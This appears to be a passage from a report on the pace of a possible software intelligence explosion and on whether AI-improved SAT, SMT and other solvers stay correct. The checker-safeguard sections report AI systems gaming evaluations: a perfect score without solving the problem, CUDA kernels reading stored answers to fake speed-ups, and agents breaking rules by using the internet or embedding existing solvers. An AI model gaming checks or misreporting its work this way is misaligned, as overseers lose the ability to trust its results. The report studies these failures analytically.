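Here S is the level of the software, for example how many problems it solves with a given amount of computing. The left side is the proportional growth rate of S, and E is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the growth rate, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, and θ sets the overall pace.

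Forethought's *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that when software does its own research, research labour is proportional to the level of the software, with the computing power for experiments held constant. Replacing E with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if λ/β is above 1. If the ratio is below 1, the software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

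With β = 1, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−1). At λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and at λ = 1.2 it takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next four look like this:

| Doubling | Months at λ = 0.5 | Months at λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 24.0 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 33.9 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 48.0 | 6.9 |

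At λ = 1.2, the doubling times shrink fast enough that an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than eight years. No real software can do that, so the equation must stop holding at some point, but it doesn't show when.

In the slower case, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. The gains still compound, because each doubling would take twice as long as the last if the research effort never grew.

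The threshold also changes if the gains pay for more equipment. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) presents a model in which better technology raises output and part of that output is reinvested. Growth then accelerates when λ/β + α exceeds 1, where α measures how strongly output depends on equipment. If α is a third, λ/β only has to exceed two thirds.

### Estimates from real software

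Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from past growth. If effort and software have both grown at steady rates for a long time, E^λ × S^(−β) must have stayed constant, so λ/β equals software's growth rate divided by effort's. Erdil and colleagues calculated this simple ratio for several kinds of software, then fitted models that allow for random jumps in progress.

| Software | Measure of effort | Simple ratio | Fitted λ/β | 90% range |
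|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish, a chess program, 2013–2024 | Test games run | 2.4 | 0.83 | About 0.58 to 1.07 |

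(The range for Stockfish follows from its standard error of 0.15.)

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. In each of the first four rows, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for how fast the software had improved, so the result depends partly on their prior assumptions. They call these conclusions tentative.

Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of its strength and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. It is also the closest to the systems in this field, since a chess program is a search guided by heuristics. Its estimate is the only one below 1, though the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. The simple ratio was almost three times as high as this estimate, so it may also be too high in other cases. Even with this data, causation could run both ways, because people may run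 more tests when the program is improving quickly.

How effort is measured may matter more than the statistics. Erdil and colleagues point out that counting people can miss growth in the computing power used for experiments. For SAT solvers, they assumed that software efficiency doubles every two years, as hardware does, so the ratio of 4.17 implies that the number of authors grew by about 8 per cent a year. If computing power was the real constraint on solver research and also doubled every two years, the same history would give a ratio of exactly 1, which means no acceleration.

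Other forecasts rely on the same few numbers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes a ratio of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues and allows about tenfold uncertainty in a related parameter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies a ratio above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that both Forethought papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. The two papers' agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

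Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training them and about four for running them. The four-month figure overstates progress in software because it includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. But Forethought also argues that new abilities have added more to the usefulness of AI than efficiency has, and a measure of efficiency leaves out most of that gain.

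Forecasts of these gains can also suffer from selection bias. People usually estimate returns in fields that have made enough progress to measure, so forecasts based on those fields will tend to be too high for a field chosen at random. Forethought cites an analysis of many classes of algorithm in which close to half had seen essentially no gain in efficiency over several decades. A forecast for AI research has to establish, among other things, whether the field will keep making measurable progress.

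### Old solvers on new computers

The estimate for SAT solvers comes from *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) asked whether two decades of better software had helped more than two decades of better hardware. They ran three old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, and three new ones, from 2016 to 2019, on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

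| Solvers | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 37 to 73, average 53 | 71 to 93, average 80 |
| Three new solvers | 77 to 106, average 94 | 188 to 195, average 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. Both combinations solved 124 formulas if we count every formula that at least one of the three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

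Starting from 53 solved formulas, new hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but together they added 138, partly because developers tune solvers for the machines of their day. MapleSat19 won the 2019 solver contest and solved the most formulas on the new computer, yet it was the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Software progress of this kind depended on hardware progress, so a forecast that holds hardware fixed can't simply use the historical rate of software progress.

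The experiment has other limits. Developers had often used the same 200 formulas to tune their solvers, which could favour newer solvers. Fichte and colleagues also did not check the solvers' answers.

Most importantly, they counted solved formulas and didn't measure how much faster the software had become. Erdil and colleagues calculated their doubling time by combining the conclusion that software mattered as much as hardware with Moore's law, which says that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows a thousandfold in twenty. But the new computer's clock was only about six times as fast as the old one's, and a solver that runs one step at a time can't use most of the extra components. If the new machine really ran these solvers 30 times as fast, the same reasoning would cut the simple ratio from 4.17 to about 2. That is still above 1, but the highest estimate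 depends heavily on using Moore's law to measure the hardware speedup.

### Do these cases foretell faster AI research?

In a 2008 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson drew opposite lessons from Eurisko. Yudkowsky thought its stall was weak evidence about more capable systems, because Eurisko changed itself blindly or by simple rules. He expected a machine that could understand and redesign programs as well as people do to search far more efficiently. Hanson agreed with Lenat that Eurisko was held back by how little it knew, and that a clever design can't replace a large stock of knowledge, which takes a long time to build.

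Language models partly support each view. As Yudkowsky would expect of a better improver, they propose sensible changes to programs, whereas Eurisko's changes often broke them. But they can do this because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, which no self-improving loop produced. The agents that worked on EAX had both advantages and still found nothing better than reducing the population size.

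Forethought's case for acceleration concerns AI that can do every part of AI research, so it doesn't depend on any of these systems having taken off. With such AI, a laboratory could run far more automated researchers than it has human ones, and each software improvement would let the same chips run more or better researchers. On this view, a faster compiler or a better SAT solver fails to take off because it improves only one small part of the process that produces the next improvement. Speeding up one Gemini kernel can never save more than about 5 per cent of training time, but a system that could speed up every part wouldn't have that limit.

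Forethought names two main obstacles. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments the automated researchers can run, and training each new generation could take months. It replies that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, so the obstacles should shrink as the software improves.

In the growth equation, suppose research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that E = √(labour × computing). If better software multiplies labour while computing stays fixed, E grows only as the square root of S, and the effective ratio is half of λ/β. A ratio of 1.2 then becomes 0.6, and growth slows. If the software also proportionally reduces the computing each experiment needs, labour and effective computing grow together and the ratio returns to 1.2. When λ/β is only a little above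 1, Forethought's reply therefore has to be almost entirely right to keep growth from slowing.

The search systems offer some evidence on this point, mostly in the sceptics' favour. Most of SATLUTION's bill was for testing solvers, so free and instant language models would have cut it by only 13 to 18 per cent. Experiments do get cheaper, but the cheaper ones don't always answer the question, and in the Lion search they were often a poor guide to larger tasks. On the other hand, people had designed both searches around slow, expensive tests, and a better researcher might learn more from each test. The Huxley-Gödel Machine saved processor time partly by making choices that got more out of its tests.

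The share of a laboratory's research that AI carries out doesn't establish how large the gains are or whether they compound, either. By Amdahl's law, a project finishes only twice as fast if AI does half the work instantly. We also can't infer β from a rising share, because the remaining problems may be getting harder just as quickly. If the models improved mainly because the laboratory bought more computing power, the rise isn't evidence of a loop that runs on software alone.

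Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes its forecasts as significantly influenced by guesswork. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* goes further, arguing that the data are weak, the models are badly specified, and targeted experiments would be more useful than further analysis of old trends.

SAT solvers would be a cheap place to begin. Running the same system from a single starting solver with one, two and four times the research effort would help to estimate λ. Running it with equal budgets from the winning solvers of different years would give a rough estimate of β. At SATLUTION's prices, three full runs would cost less than $50,000. The experiment would have to prevent the language models from using knowledge of later solvers from their training data, since a model trained on text about the solvers of 2025 will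 easily improve one from 2010.

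## Where correctness held and where it broke

A SAT experiment like that could rely on a checker to reject wrong answers, but many of the other systems had weaker protection.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Some systems let the heuristic choose only among legal steps. A learned clause selector, for example, can slow a prover down, but every clause it picks already follows from the axioms. Other systems put no limits on the solver and had a checker examine a certificate for each answer. A third group ran tests, which catch errors only on the inputs tried. The rest had only the score the improver was trying to raise, so they had no independent way to tell a real improvement from a false one.

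When a bad result got through, the fault was in one of four places. The specification could differ from what people meant. The test harness, which runs the solver and passes on its output, could skip a step. The checker could accept something false, or the score could reward the wrong thing.

| Safeguard | System | Failure | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal steps | ENIGMA and learned Vampire | No known false proofs | – |
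| Legal steps | MaLARea | Worthless proofs from contradictory axioms | Specification |
| Legal steps | MLGO and Magellan | No known wrong programs | – |
| Certificates | SATLUTION | Four versions with wrong answers or invalid proofs, all rejected | Solver |
| Certificates | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Three false proofs counted as correct | Test harness |
| Certificates | Lean's kernel, July 2026 | False disproof of the Collatz conjecture | Checker |
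| Certificates | Aristotle | Valid proof of an easier problem than Erdős meant | Specification |
| Certificates | Rewrites checked by Alive2 | A couple of wrong verdicts | Checker |
| Tests | AlphaDev | No known errors | – |
| Tests | AI CUDA Engineer | False speed-ups | Test harness and specification |
| Tests | Integer-sequence programs | Some wrong on later terms | Specification |
| Score | Eurisko | A heuristic that took credit for others' work | Score |
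| Score | Architecture search with shared weights | Rankings barely related to true accuracy | Score |
| Score | Lion search | Programs that worked only on small tasks | Score |
| Score | Self-Taught Optimizer | Accuracy above 1,000 per cent | Score |
| Score | Darwin Gödel Machine | Perfect score without solving the problem | Score |

These rows do not give failure rates, because some errors may have gone undetected. SATLUTION's four bad versions were recorded because a checker caught them, but a rare error in AlphaDev's number decoder could have passed its tests. Specification faults occurred under three of the four safeguards, and a stricter checker would not have prevented them.

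### Legal choices that gave wrong answers

Restricting a heuristic to legal steps works only if the steps are correct. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes nine weeks of tuning cvc5, a mature SMT solver. SMT solvers extend SAT to formulas about numbers and other data. Given "x is a whole number, x > 3 and x < 5", cvc5 should answer "satisfiable" and give x = 4.

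Language-model agents proposed 4,545 changes to cvc5's settings but could not edit its code. A setting might turn on a simplification or decide how long each strategy runs. cvc5's developers wrote every option, so any combination the solver accepts should give correct answers.

Some combinations produced wrong assignments. A separate program called Dolmen checked each assignment against its formula and found 6,661 wrong assignments in 111 of roughly 4,000 measurement runs. Wang and colleagues suspect bugs in how cvc5 builds assignments. The system rejected any change for a group of problems if the change had produced a wrong assignment in that group. Dolmen found no wrong answers in the final evaluation on 78,844 problems, but the researchers had first removed three options for correctness.

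People usually run a solver with settings that many others have already tried. An automatic search tries thousands of unusual combinations, so it is more likely to trigger an existing bug. Learned inlining rules carry the same risk.

The first two weeks of the project had no such protection. The score counted every run that ended before the time limit, including crashes, so a setting that made cvc5 crash could look like an improvement. A person noticed this in the second week and changed the score to count actual answers, and Dolmen was added after that.

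### When is a checker enough?

Answers plausibly stay correct when the checker is simple and independent of the solver, and the improver can't alter it. The best evidence for this comes from SAT. Green and colleagues had agents write solvers for 189 families of formulas. The formulas in each family came from a common source, such as one puzzle or one verification tool. The researchers selected 567 solvers, which together had nearly 500,000 lines of code, far too much for them to read.

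When the best solver for each family was run on formulas from the other families, the checking software rejected answers from only seven pairings of solver and family. One rejection exposed a real error in a solver written for circuit-routing problems. The solver read its input in 64-kilobyte blocks, and if a block ended just after a minus sign, it lost the sign and read "not x" as "x". A person could easily miss this bug, and ordinary tests probably would too, because it requires an extremely long clause with a minus sign right at the end of a block.

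The other six rejections were false alarms. The proofs were valid, but the unverified program that fills in missing details mishandled clauses that contained the same entry twice. The verified checkers accepted no known wrong answers.

Other cases count against the hypothesis. Alive2 is independent of the language models whose output it checks, and they cannot alter it, but it examines only a limited number of loop iterations. Aristotle produced a valid proof of the wrong statement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not edit their benchmark, but one still gamed it.

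Write-protecting the checker's code isn't enough to isolate the checker from the improver. Some of the AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups came from kernels that left the checker's code unchanged but read the correct answer from memory.

An independent checker is not always necessary, either. ENIGMA relied on sound inference rules, and exhaustive tests covered AlphaDev's short sorting routines.

The hypothesis must therefore also require that the checker covers every case and that the statement it checks is the intended one. With these conditions added, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture is the only clear counterexample among these systems, because it got past two separate checkers.

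### Two solvers written by language models

Two studies from 2026 test what happens when a language model writes a whole solver and certificates cover few or none of its answers. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build an SMT solver without writing any code themselves. The solver, which the agent connected to the SAT solver CaDiCaL, handles one theory, equality with unknown functions. The only assumption about these functions is that equal inputs give equal outputs, so "a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b)" is unsatisfiable.

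With 180 seconds per problem, the new solver solved 7,468 problems, compared with 7,500 for the mature solver Z3 and 7,494 for cvc5. It was often slower, finishing within a second of the fastest solver on 6,486 problems, while Z3 did so on 7,491. Turning off one of the agent's own features, which passes information back to the SAT solver during the search, raised the total to 7,478.

The agent's first version ignored "and" and "or". A later bug made the solver report "unsatisfiable" for formulas that had solutions. The agent fixed such bugs well once it had an example of a wrong answer, so the researchers had it write a program that generates random formulas and compares the solver's results with those of an established solver.

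Certificates were much harder to produce. Janota and Olšák asked for a Lean proof of every "unsatisfiable" answer. The agent had trouble working out which steps Lean could complete automatically and which it had to spell out, and for one type of problem the researchers eventually wrote an example proof by hand. Lean accepted only 285 of 4,169 proofs, or about 7 per cent. Most of the others failed because a Lean tactic failed or Lean ran out of time. The researchers found no erroneous proofs, but the other 93 per cent of these answers are supported only by testing.

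Even the 285 accepted proofs depend on some of the agent's code, because the solver both translates the original formula into Lean and writes the proof. If the translation added or altered an assumption, Lean could accept a valid proof about a different formula. SAT checkers avoid this problem by reading the original formula directly.

The second study, *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026), describes CoreForge, a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. The researchers discussed about 30 papers with ChatGPT and turned the discussions into instructions for the coding agent Codex. They avoided showing either tool the code of existing solvers. After about four weeks on a $20 subscription plan, they had more than 25,000 lines of C++.

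Three versions gave no wrong answers in tests on random formulas and 417 competition problems. Similar tests during development had exposed errors, which Codex then fixed. Other solvers had already found the best answer to every competition problem, so the competition tests would have missed a bug that appeared only on harder problems.

Nobody inspected CoreForge's code in detail, so it is unclear whether the code implements the intended algorithms or merely passes the benchmarks. The agent implemented some ideas only partially or differently from the papers, which gives some reason for doubt. Such differences would not affect the correctness of the answers if each came with a checked proof that no better assignment exists. They would still matter for research, because when a solver labelled with a published algorithm runs slowly, a reader needs to know whether the algorithm or the code is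 the cause.

### What checking costs

According to Codel and colleagues, checking a SAT proof takes roughly as long as finding it, although proofs in a more detailed format are much faster to check. The organisers of the 2025 competition asked whether a future track should rank solvers by their combined solving and checking time.

On average, Green and colleagues' specialised solvers scored 12 times better than the best of four past competition winners on each problem family when only solving time was counted, and 5 times better when the time to check proofs was included. In one family, including checking time took the solver from 917 times better than the baseline to 3.6 times worse. The agent had found a quick way to produce proofs that took very long to check. Its score left out checking time, so it had little reason to avoid this.

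The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) shows that many answers can go uncertified. Its problems use weighted constraints on variables that are either 0 or 1, such as 3x + 2y + z ≥ 4. Solvers had one hour per problem and checkers had five, with a limit of 100 gigabytes per proof. The solvers generated more than 5 terabytes of proofs, and to handle them the organisers ran 13 jobs at once on each machine instead of 16.

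Producing a proof slowed the best solvers only a little. On problems with no quantity to optimise, one version of the solver RoundingSat solved 393 of 492 without writing proofs and 392 with them. Checking the proofs was harder, and 5 of those 392 answers were "unsatisfiable" verdicts without a certificate.

On optimisation problems, counting only certified answers reversed the order of the top two proof-writing solvers. A version of RoundingSat with symmetry breaking solved 319 problems and one without it solved 318, but only 308 and 317 of those answers were certified. Another solver, Exact, lost 35 of its 297 answers under the same rule. Local-PB, which won both main rankings, does not appear in either certified ranking.

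A notice in the Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) calls an "unsatisfiable" answer without a proof "not reliable". For these answers, the organisers fall back on comparing solvers' answers, as the first SAT competitions did.

In the SAT Competition's parallel track, a solver has to supply evidence only when it answers "satisfiable". SAtRes entered two versions of Mallob there, and the one that checked its proofs while running was "significantly weaker overall" than the one that won. Checking explains only part of that gap, because the two versions differed in other ways. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* that the checked version had to use CaDiCaL instead of Kissat to get suitable proofs. The winning version also used Satsuma.

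Requiring certificates can also exclude a good technique that nobody yet knows how to certify. The SAT Competition has an Experimental Track for solvers that use such techniques, but they receive an award only if they outperform one of the top three solvers in the main track.

### Failures that leave every answer correct

Checking a solver's answers doesn't reveal which problems it has become too slow to finish. Wang and colleagues tested the tuned version of cvc5 on problems from the 2026 competition that had played no part in the tuning. It solved 640 problems about whole numbers with multiplication, compared with 481 for the official version, but 504 of the corresponding problems about real numbers, compared with 556. The official figures came from other machines, so small differences mean little. CoreForge's weaknesses were also concentrated, with two families accounting for 35 of the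 41 problems that it missed and one leading solver solved.

Overfitting can be just as hard to see. One of Green and colleagues' specialised solvers, built for a family of graph-colouring formulas, scored about 10,000 times worse than the baseline on held-out formulas. One of these had renamed variables and reordered clauses, and the agent had seen no such example. This was an exception, as a typical solver scored almost the same on held-out and training formulas.

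Good results on held-out formulas did not always carry over to the programs that use SAT solvers. The researchers built a specialised solver for CBMC, which looks for bugs in C code. On held-out formulas taken from CBMC, it scored about 1.5 times better than the baseline. Once installed in CBMC and run on new C programs, it took more than twice as long as CBMC's usual solvers, and about nine times as long with checking included. Those figures cover only the 13 of 15 tasks that the specialised solver finished with checking.

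Certificates also don't show where an answer came from. Seven of the 567 original runs broke the rules by using the internet or including an existing solver in the submitted code. A borrowed solver's proofs are as valid as any others, so Green and colleagues had language models search the agents' records and code for violations, reviewed the flagged cases themselves and repeated those runs.

Code that nobody understands is a longer-term problem. SATLUTION's developers could not separate the effects of its changes, and Green and colleagues used language models to classify what their solvers did. If such a solver slows down when its input changes, its owners may find it easier to generate a new one than to repair it. That may be acceptable for a $37 program whose answers are all checked, but it is much less so for a compiler, where one undetected error can spread to every program it builds.

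Green and colleagues' solvers compared pairs of circuit designs faster than the standard tool in two hardware projects, even with checking included, although in one project the solver could handle only half of the new cases. Building a specialised solver took an hour and a half on average, and in the researchers' simulations it was the best choice for most families once there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve. The savings in expert labour are harder to measure. Agents wrote the code for LLM2SMT and CoreForge, but experts chose the methods, ran many of the tests and recognised when something was wrong.

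For SAT, the benefits outweigh the risks when the workload is large, a general-purpose solver is available as a fallback, and the checker stays on after deployment. Checking is easy to leave off because, by default, the verification tools in Green and colleagues' tests accepted their solvers' answers without requiring proofs. If someone installs a machine-written solver in such a tool and leaves checking off to save time, a bug like the lost minus sign could cause the tool to approve a faulty design.
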